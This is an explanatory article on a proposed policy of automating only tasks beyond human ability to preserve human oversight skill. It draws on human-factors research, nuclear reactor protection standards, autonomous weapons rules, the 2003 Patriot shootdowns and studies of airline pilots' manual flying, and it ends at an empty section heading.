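# Restricting automation to tasks beyond human ability as a safety and oversight policy

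## The rule and the argument for it

The complementarity-only rule is a proposed policy of automating only tasks beyond human ability and leaving all others to people. Automation here means handing a task from a person to a machine. The rule is meant to improve safety. Machines fail, and people who still do the work themselves should be better at noticing a machine's errors, judging its output and taking over from it. These abilities are together called oversight capacity. The worry that automation erodes human skill is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). In 1951, psychologists who studied air traffic control wrote that a pilot who relied too heavily on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand.

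Which tasks the rule allows to be automated depends on what "beyond human ability" means. The strict reading covers only tasks that no person or team could do at all, even with ample time. The performance reading covers tasks that no person or team could do at the required speed, scale or accuracy. The comparative reading, the loosest, covers any task that the machine does better than the people who now do it.

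Suppose a hospital has software that looks for early tumours in chest scans. It misses fewer tumours than the hospital's own radiologists do, and a panel of leading specialists would match it if they had half an hour per scan. The hospital is considering using the software to check the day's dozen scans, with results due tomorrow, and to search ten million stored scans within a month for a newly described sign of disease. The strict reading of the rule bars both uses, because people can examine any one of these scans and, with enough years, could examine them all. The performance reading bars the software from checking the day's scans, because the panel could check them to the same standard in time, but allows it to search the stored scans. The comparative reading allows both uses.

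Under the two looser readings, the set of permitted tasks also changes over time. On the performance reading, a manager can put a task beyond human ability by setting a shorter deadline. On the comparative reading, more tasks may be automated whenever machines improve or staff lose skill.

### Neighbouring rules

A requirement for human review is a different policy because it leaves the machine in place and adds a person to check it. Many of the American bills classified in Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* take this approach. The reviewer may never do the underlying task, so review alone provides little practice at it.

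Reserving whole occupations for people is another distinct policy. Licensing already does this for around a fifth of American jobs, according to *Human by Law*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Bill Gates's idea of "Human Reserved" jobs, which Axios reported in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), would keep chosen work for people even where AI could do it. A licence determines who may practise, but it can leave the holder free to use many kinds of machines. Work can also be reserved for reasons other than safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes tasks where customers prefer a human provider and tasks that may call for human moral judgement. Subsidising AI that helps workers changes what developers find worth building, but it doesn't forbid anything.

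A principle from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale sounds much closer to the complementarity-only rule. His book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) sets out four laws, and in an interview, Selinger and Pasquale's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), he gives the first as "robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them". The laws are addressed to the people who build robots, as he explains in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*. He would secure the first law by maintaining or adjusting existing rules of tort, contract, reimbursement and professional licensing, according to an account of a talk he gave, Brooklyn Law School's *In New Book, Professor Frank Pasquale sets the New Laws of Robotics* (2020). He does not object to machines that help with work people can do, and his examples include doctors, nurses, teachers and journalists working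 with computer scientists on systems to assist them. A strict complementarity-only rule would forbid many such systems, including an aid that drafts a nurse's notes, because nurses can write the notes themselves. Pasquale wants professionals to keep their place in the work, but the rule is meant to protect unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without the automated aid.

A search found no law or major proposal that adopts the complementarity-only rule in pure form. Evidence on the rule therefore has to come from partial versions of it and from industries that automated tasks people could already do.

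### Engineering origins

Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University produced the air traffic control study while drawing up a research plan for the American authorities. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) listed what people and the machines of the day each did better. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Some of these comparisons rested on measurement. In one set of flight tests, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them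 their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft, which the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin doing.

Applied literally, the list assigns each task to whichever side does it better, which is effectively the comparative reading. Fitts and colleagues cautioned that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and machines have since surpassed people in several of the abilities listed as human strengths. The group also doubted that people could supervise automatic equipment, because they thought men "on the whole, are poor monitors." They proposed that machines should monitor people, so that no controller could, for example, assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Under that proposal, people stay in active control while machines check their work, which is nearly the reverse of what most advocates of human oversight now want.

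In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that once an engineer describes a human function in terms that also fit a machine, someone can in principle build a machine that performs it better, so the comparison leads designers to remove the person from the system. Jordan considered people and machines complementary, not comparable, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible. For him, the design problem was how to make them work together. The complementarity-only rule has little in common with Jordan's position beyond the word "complementary". It still sorts tasks into two groups by comparing them with human ability, and it gives designers little guidance on work that a person and a machine do jointly.

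In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the role of operators in automated process plants. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to eliminate them, yet still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and designers may give little thought to helping the operator perform them. These duties usually include watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

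The complementarity-only rule reverses the practice Bainbridge described, in which designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest. Under the rule, machines do only what people can't. This gives people a fuller job, but not necessarily a sensible one, because the limit of human ability may divide a task as awkwardly as the limit of what engineers could automate in 1983. The rule also gives the hard parts to machines, so people practise mainly on the easier ones.

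### The safety argument in five steps

The case for the rule runs as follows:

1. Automating work that people can do removes their practice.
2. Lost practice lowers skill.
3. Oversight and takeover need that skill.
4. Barring the automation preserves the skill.
5. The preserved skill is worth the output and safety forgone.

Step one is close to true by definition when a machine does the whole task, unless people arrange otherwise. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night operators ran the process by hand unless managers stayed to stop them. She suggested officially giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift. This kind of requirement is a practice floor, which sets a minimum amount of recent hands-on practice while automation stays in use.

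Step two covers two kinds of loss. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which people learn it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to medical training and gives the example of a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. The paper adds a third failure, mis-skilling, in which the learner picks up a flawed skill that looks sound.

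Bainbridge explained how such losses occur in a control room. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Fine timing fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Diagnosis suffers too, because people easily recall only the knowledge they use often, and they build knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. She also noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her account of this problem, now called never-skilling, predates generative AI by at least thirty years.

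How far this carries over to AI is less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Habitual use of satellite navigation predicts worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, but two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. The main field study of AI and deskilling, on colonoscopy, is disputed. Margondai and colleagues consider the question open for generative AI, which can compose an answer as well as handle the storage and arithmetic that earlier tools took over. The calculator studies seem to offer little reassurance here, because a pupil with a calculator still has to set up the problem and so gets more practice than a radiologist who signs finished reports.

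*The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains the link between skill and oversight in step three by restating Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless in a takeover. But monitors need more than skill. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. To take over, a monitor also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn it, but a monitor who has to act at once has no time to do this.

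Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag, is a further obstacle. Tsim and colleagues report an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were without explanations, and the students' confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. Because the participants were students, the experiment does not show how much an expert's skill would protect against this. Margondai and colleagues nonetheless identify automatic acceptance of AI output as the main failure in experiments on teams of people and AI.

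The rule itself creates a harder problem for step three. The tasks it reserves for people have no machine to oversee, so the skills people keep by doing them must be useful on the tasks machines perform, which are beyond human ability. On the strict reading, nobody can take over such a task, by definition. Checking the machine's work is also a problem. Bainbridge asked which of a computer's decisions the monitor should accept if the computer makes them because human judgement is inadequate, and she called this "an impossible task".

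The argument is stronger on the performance reading. Radiologists who read scans every day could check a few hundred of the ten million archive results, because only the volume is beyond them. If the software failed, they could also continue with the most urgent cases. Step three therefore depends on skill at ordinary tasks carrying over to the machine's tasks, which is most likely when the machine does the same thing faster or in greater quantity.

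On step four, a ban keeps people doing the work and so preserves whatever practice the work provides. It does not provide practice at rare emergencies, which people working by hand seldom meet either. Bainbridge proposed simulators for this, and training in general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, might need the most spending on training. Her remedies all leave the automation running, so they are alternatives to the rule for maintaining skill.

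The rule's drawback appears at step five. Orly Lobel, a law professor, objects to recent laws that ban or slow AI that would improve welfare or even save lives. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) also complains that debates on driverless trucks confuse safety with the separate question of lost jobs. That second criticism doesn't apply to the complementarity-only rule, which is defended on safety grounds. But people can drive, so a strict rule would rule out self-driving vehicles, which Pasquale himself notes promise to prevent many thousands of deaths a year. Drivers would stay in practice, but those deaths would not be prevented.

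Some invented figures show how the case for the rule depends on how often the software fails and whether anyone notices. Suppose that practised radiologists working alone miss 10 tumours per thousand scans. Software with out-of-practice checkers misses 6, but the same checkers miss 20 when the software is down and they must work alone. If the software is down for a share *d* of scans, automation leads to 6(1 − *d*) + 20*d*, or 6 + 14*d*, missed tumours per thousand. Under the rule, the radiologists stay in practice and work without the software, so they miss 10. The rule therefore leads to fewer missed tumours only if *d* is above 4/14, about 29 per cent. If the software instead sometimes goes wrong unnoticed, and the team then misses 100 per thousand, the rule is better once this happens on more than about 4 per cent of scans. Never-skilling would also strengthen the case for the rule, because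 the figure of 20 would rise with each new intake of staff.

If a practice floor of regular hands-on sessions kept the checkers at 10 misses when working alone, automation would never do worse than the rule during outages, however frequent. The rule has an advantage in this example only if people can't be kept in practice by less restrictive means.

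## Automation for events too fast for people: reactor protection and missile defence

Nuclear engineers and air-defence forces already decide what to automate based partly on whether people can act in time. Their rules are the closest working examples of the performance reading, with speed as the main test.

### The thirty-minute criterion

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure and temperature, and starts a protective action, such as shutting down the reactor, when one of them crosses a set limit. In Germany, a national committee on nuclear safety standards, the Kerntechnischer Ausschuss (KTA), sets the standard for these systems. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985) requires designs in which operators need not start any protective action by hand in the first 30 minutes of an accident. Any action the plant needs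 sooner must therefore start automatically. The standard allows justified exceptions for very rare events, such as an external impact on the plant during refuelling.

Half an hour is far longer than a person needs to press a shutdown button. It leaves time to work out what has gone wrong and choose a response, with a margin for crews who are slow or confused. The criterion therefore gives machines some tasks that a good crew could finish in ten minutes.

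The 30-minute rule limits how early a plant may depend on its operators, but it doesn't limit what machines may do later. The same clause makes automatic protection the norm and allows manual intervention only in justified exceptional cases. This is only half of a complementarity-only rule, because it doesn't reserve the slower tasks for people.

*Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advises inspectors that safety systems should work for about 30 minutes without relying on operators, though it also considers actions that operators may take within that period.

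The 1984 version of the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, sets the minimum time that a safety analysis must allow for operators to respond. If an accident leaves less time than that, the designer can't rely on operators and has to automate the action or change the system. A later conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes the 1984 requirements as simple rules for preliminary design, with deliberately conservative margins.

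The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the current edition, covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time limits on manual actions. The society reaffirmed it in 2024. Validation matters because a time limit is only useful if real crews can meet it, and their speed may change as their training or equipment changes.

### One accident under the rule

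When a large coolant pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the pressure drops and the protection system quickly shuts down the chain reaction. It also starts pumps that inject water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. A crew could not be relied on to diagnose the break and do all this in time, so the performance reading of the complementarity-only rule allows the automation. The strict reading would ban it because operators with ample time could start the same pumps themselves, even though it is one of the most basic safety systems in a nuclear plant.

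The tank then begins to empty. Before it runs dry, the pumps have to switch from injection to recirculation, drawing water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. A larger break empties the tank faster. Suppose the tank lasts 25 minutes after a large break and five hours after a small one. The German criterion requires an automatic switchover for the large break. For the small break, the time limit alone would let designers leave the switchover to the crew. But the automatic equipment will work after the small break too, and designers have little reason to disable it. Automation built for the fastest accidents can therefore also deprive crews of practice at handling slower ones.

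Some American plants left this switchover to operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, began considering in 1978 whether to require more automation, according to its *Item B-17*. When its staff estimated the costs and benefits in 1982, the NRC already required automatic switchover at recent and future plants, so the question mainly concerned older ones.

The staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later, when they have more time. They assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 attempts, which makes the controls 100 times more reliable than operators in the early period and 10 times more reliable later. The comparative reading would therefore allow automation in both periods.

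NRC staff estimated that more automation would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants and prevented 7,800 person-rem of radiation exposure (the total dose across everyone exposed), or about $9,200 per person-rem. They warned that a more detailed analysis could change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. In 2000, the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, relying instead on improvements that plants had already made, including better operator training, simulators matched to individual plants and emergency procedures based on symptoms.

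Designers can time a task to check it against a limit, but setting the limit requires judgement. The German criterion would require automation of a 25-minute switchover that some American plants left to their crews, because the two countries' regulators wanted different margins and differed in how far they trusted training.

### Assigning the remaining tasks

Speed is only one consideration in the method that Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) developed for the NRC. Their report, *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (NUREG/CR-3331), describes how a small team of engineers and human-factors specialists should divide control functions between operators and machines.

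For each function, the team first asks whether automation is mandatory. It is mandatory if conditions would harm people, if the task needs speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy requires it. If engineers can build a reliable system at reasonable cost, the team automates the function. If they can't, the team has to redefine the function or find another engineering solution.

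The team then asks whether a person must perform the function because of a law, a labour agreement or the need for people to keep control of basic decisions, such as whether the plant runs at all. For the remaining functions, the team considers whether a person or a machine would perform more reliably. It may also divide a function between them, for example by having a machine collect and display information while an operator decides what to do.

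Next, the team considers what operators need to do to understand the plant. Operators work from a mental model of how the plant is built, how it usually behaves and its last known condition. Pulliam and colleagues warned that automated systems can weaken this model because, "by relieving the operator of control tasks, they deprive him of much information". Their method therefore gives operators some tasks that a machine could do equally well, provided the tasks are neither demeaning nor too difficult. The team can also move tasks from machines to operators if operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.

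Like the complementarity-only rule, this step aims to preserve oversight capacity, but it does so by selecting useful tasks rather than by barring machines from every task people can do. The final steps specify what operators must still be able to see and control when a function is automatic, including what they need to diagnose a fault and intervene in an emergency.

The method does not set a precise boundary for human ability. Pulliam and colleagues called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" and found no reliable tools for measuring probable human performance. They recommended that teams use available data but ultimately rely on expert judgement, with the chair making the final decision.

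### Keeping reactor operators in practice

American regulations combine automatic protection with minimum practice requirements for operators. Section 55.53, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, requires each licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties.

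An operator may spend much of a shift watching a stable plant, so time on shift does not guarantee practice at difficult tasks. Section 55.59 therefore requires continuing training in programmes of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. Annual exercises include starting up and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Exercises on a two-year cycle include responding to a failed instrument, control rods that won't move and a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction.

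Operators can use a simulator for exercises they don't perform at the plant. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else handles the controls, which gives them less manual practice. The NRC may approve a plant's own training programme in place of the listed exercises if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

Like Bainbridge's remedies, these rules leave the automation running. They require operators to rehearse both rare accidents and failures of automatic equipment. They mostly take time and training, while a ban would also sacrifice the speed and reliability of automatic protection.

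The right amount of practice is uncertain. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that minimum practice requirements, which airline pilots also have, count practice and test proficiency at fixed intervals. They would start from the errors people need to detect without automated help and how long people must keep detecting them before help arrives. None of the evidence they review isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided detection, so it doesn't directly support requiring seven shifts rather than five or ten.

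Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, has no fixed number of shifts. The NRC published it as a final rule on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Training, examination, and proficiency program* lets each plant design its own programme for keeping operators proficient, subject to NRC approval, and requires a full requalification examination at least every 24 months. A tailored programme could fit an unusual reactor better than a count of shifts, but outsiders will find it harder to compare plants or notice when a requirement has become too weak.

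### American policy on supervised autonomous weapons

In air defence, an incoming missile may leave operators only seconds or minutes to respond, and a large attack may present more targets than they can handle. The main American policy on weapons that can respond by themselves is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

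Under the directive, senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The 2012 version exempted certain supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons could not select people as targets, and their operators had to be able to stop an engagement before it caused unacceptable damage.

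The 2023 version kept the exemption but limited it to materiel targets, such as missiles. It added another exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Both versions require realistic testing, operator training and controls that trained operators can readily understand, even for weapons exempt from senior approval.

The directive resembles the performance reading because it has special rules for attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle. But it sets no threshold in seconds or number of targets, so its boundary is much less precise than the German reactor criterion. It also allows autonomous weapons for slower engagements if senior officials approve them. Speed therefore determines how much review a proposal receives, and some of the weapons that leave operators the least time to intervene don't need the highest level of approval.

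### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can let it fire automatically or decide for themselves whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on the night of 22–23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot also died. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, but nobody was hurt.

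The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed their battery was the target and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

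Other factors contributed besides the operators' actions. The board also criticised the broad criteria that Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles and found that the battery lacked its normal communications equipment. The Tornado's identification system, which should have marked the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed.

The crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so human approval failed as well as automatic classification. In the Navy case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was set to fire automatically, but its launchers were on standby. When the system reported a ballistic missile, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and Patriot fired without a further human decision.

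The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a report on Patriot's wartime performance in 2005. Its task force found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Such procedures would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

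Even a low error rate can be dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. Alongside nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew would need to know this to judge how much to trust an alarm, and exercises with mostly genuine targets could mislead them.

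The task force called for more reliable identification of friendly aircraft, better sharing of information between units and more operator control over major actions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns, recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and give crews more expertise. He criticised training that relied on routine drills and argued that operators supervising Patriot had to understand the system well enough to recognise when its output was unreliable.

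### Supervising what is too fast

A person who can't do a task in the time available often can't check it in that time either. To stop a mistaken launch, an operator has to notice the alarm, assess the target, decide that the machine is wrong and cancel the engagement. If this takes 90 seconds and the operator has 60, a button that stops the launch offers little protection, because the operator would have to press it before knowing whether that is the right choice.

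Checking a result can be much quicker than producing it. For example, a radio call might immediately identify an aircraft as friendly, even if the operator could not have calculated its path. Whether a person can supervise the system live therefore depends on how long the check takes and whether the necessary information is available, and the time needed to do the whole task is only a rough guide to this.

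Reactor designers can often reduce the need for a live check by making a mistaken action relatively safe. KTA distinguishes protective actions that could block another protective action if started by mistake from those that could not, such as emergency shutdown. The plant may lose some electricity generation if a false alarm triggers a shutdown, but operators don't have to decide within seconds whether to stop it. KTA tells designers to avoid actions that could interfere with other protection and to justify any they keep.

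Patriot crews have no default as safe as shutting down a reactor. Firing at a false target can kill friendly pilots, while holding fire can let a real missile through. Much of the case for automatic reactor protection therefore doesn't apply to air defence, even though both use automation for its speed.

Engineers can also check a fast system before anyone needs it. KTA recommends that designers use at least two physically different signals to detect each accident, so that one kind of faulty measurement is less likely to disable the protection. The system can also compare separate channels, for example by starting an action when two out of three agree. Staff must be able to test the protection system while the reactor runs, and an automatic record lets them investigate events afterwards. These checks depend on people who understand testing, design and failure analysis, and running the plant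 by hand would not teach them all of those skills.

People can also make some of the important decisions about Patriot before an alarm. They choose how the software classifies missiles, when a battery may fire automatically and what information a crew needs before firing. A commander could allow automatic fire only during a large attack and require human approval at other times. This would follow the performance reading more closely than one setting for every situation and give crews more practice at judging targets, but crews would have to recognise a large attack early enough to change the setting.

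## Airline pilots and manual flying

Reactor protection and missile defence rely on automation partly because people are too slow, but airlines automated work that pilots had done by hand for decades. The strict reading of the complementarity-only rule would have barred most of this automation. Regulators have instead accepted it and tried to keep pilots in practice at manual flying.

### What autoflight systems do

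An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold or change its heading and altitude, and an autothrottle adjusts engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. The flight director calculates the control inputs needed to follow the route and shows them to the pilot as cues. Together these systems can control the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Transportation, which includes the country's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

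Manual flying can involve more or less automation. A pilot may move the controls but still rely on the flight director to calculate what the aircraft should do next. A pilot flying on raw data works from the basic instruments without the flight director.

Senior FAA officials told the auditors that airline pilots use automation about 90 per cent of the time, but nobody had checked that estimate across the industry. Pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to flight data cited in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) by RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas. On a two-hour flight, the officials' estimate would mean about 12 minutes of manual flying, more than twice the average in the airlines' data.

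Pilots can't always choose to fly by hand. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, and airlines have to use the autopilot to hold altitude that precisely. Under the performance reading, the rule would probably allow the autopilot there.

### Tests of pilots' manual skills

Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*, studied whether pilots who had recently flown by hand did it better. The fullest account is Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). In the thesis, 66 pilots from one airline flew a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They followed the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the runway's centreline and the correct descent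 path, through cloud and a crosswind. The cloud still hid the runway when they reached the lowest permitted height, so they had to climb away on one engine.

Examiners judged that 78 per cent of the pilots handled the aircraft to the standard the airline wanted, while 22 per cent were tolerable but notably weaker. None had failed the routine licence check they took just before the experiment. Performance was not significantly related to total flying hours, but it was related to the number of manual approaches flown in the previous month, which averaged three and ranged from none to ten. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of −0.44 between recent manual approaches and speed variation after adjusting for total hours.

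That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. Ebbatson also compared recent practice with some 70 measures of performance, and 12 relationships were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the weaker results may be flukes. The airspeed result was one of the strongest, and it matters because poor speed control contributes to many fatal accidents that involve manual handling.

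Ebbatson's pilots flew short routes and landed often. He suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who spend most of their hours in cruise. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, included both. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline, in four groups that separated recent practice from seniority:

| Group | Pilots | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
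|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than the short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than anything else measured. Haslbeck and Hörmann concluded that recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total hours or time since flight school. The long-haul first officers had left flight school more recently than the short-haul captains but had made about a seventh as many landings in the past month.

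A related experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared the two extremes, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains broke a licensing limit on deviation from the approach path, against two of the 30 first officers. The experiment used a similar scenario and the same kinds of pilot as the larger study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

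### Handling the controls and keeping track of the flight

Flying by hand requires pilots to move the controls accurately, keep track of their position and recognise failed instruments. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested all three skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Their 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for American airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

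The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. While descending towards the airport, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying manually on raw data, and 1 of 48 on autopilot. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on raw data, and 4 of 48 on autopilot. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a real difference. The pilots had more trouble when they broke off the landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions.

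The pilots did much worse when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised. Four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course. Seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most still knew how to tune and fly to a beacon, but they tended to go wrong because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were or prepare for the next step.

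The researchers then disabled the warnings that normally identify failed instruments. When they made every airspeed display inaccurate, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Half the pilots triggered that warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers a few familiar failures.

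Casner and colleagues counted errors big enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hörmann's *Flying the Needles* measured average distance from the ideal path. The second study's finding that manual handling had eroded seems to conflict with the first, but a pilot can become less precise without making many large errors. Similarly, Ebbatson's examiners found even the weaker pilots' flying tolerable.

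### How far the studies show cause

None of the three main studies assigned pilots at random to fly more or less by hand. In Ebbatson's sample, confident pilots may have switched off the autopilot more often because they were already good at flying without it. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. They suspect that years of not keeping track of what the automation was doing had weakened these pilots' skills, but less attentive pilots might have made more errors anyway.

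Haslbeck and Hörmann reduced the first problem by selecting participants at random and comparing fleets with very different schedules. But the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar still warned in a follow-up analysis, *Stirring the Pot* (2018), that aircraft type could explain some of the difference. Because both fleets had autopilots, the study is better evidence that frequent landings maintain manual flying skill than that using an autopilot on a given flight reduces it.

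An older experiment gives stronger evidence that disuse causes loss. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills remained good, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had declined significantly. Because the researchers tested the same people before and after the break, differences in age or career can't explain the result. However, four months without any flying is a more complete break than working pilots get, since they can still follow what the autopilot does when they use it.

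Simulators let researchers create emergencies that would be too dangerous in the air, but pilots can perform better or worse in them than they would on a real flight. Ebbatson told his crews beforehand which systems would be missing, while a real failure may come as a surprise. Casner and colleagues made their test harder than normal flying by disabling warnings and telling the second pilot not to point out problems. None of these studies measured whether pilots with less practice have more accidents.

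### A hard landing at East Midlands

Ebbatson's thesis describes an accident in which poor handling combined with confusion about the automation. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England decided to fly the approach by hand, in fairly good weather. They switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust but kept the flight director on. They forgot to select its approach mode, so it never cued them to descend, and the aircraft flew through the correct descent path and ended up slightly above it.

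The crew noticed, switched off the flight director and continued on raw data. They still had enough distance to recover, but the pilot couldn't settle the aircraft, which swung about the approach path and lost too much speed. It reached the runway with little energy left, and the pilot had to raise the nose unusually high to slow the descent. The aircraft landed heavily and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. In 2002, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft before the landing and that inadequate manual flying was a significant factor.

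Practice flying on raw data wouldn't necessarily have prevented the missed mode selection, which was a mistake about what the automation was doing. It should help prevent unstable approaches like the one that followed, which was a failure of handling. A ban on flight directors and autopilots would have prevented the first mistake, because the crew would have had no mode to select. But the crew got into trouble while choosing to fly by hand with working automation available, so practice on passenger flights also has risks.

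Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, as a sign of inadequate manual flying. But according to a summary by the DOT Office of Inspector General, American investigators found that the crew also misunderstood the automation, failed to monitor their falling airspeed and didn't properly abandon the landing. More practice at manual flying would address only some of these failures.

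### Guidance and minimum practice

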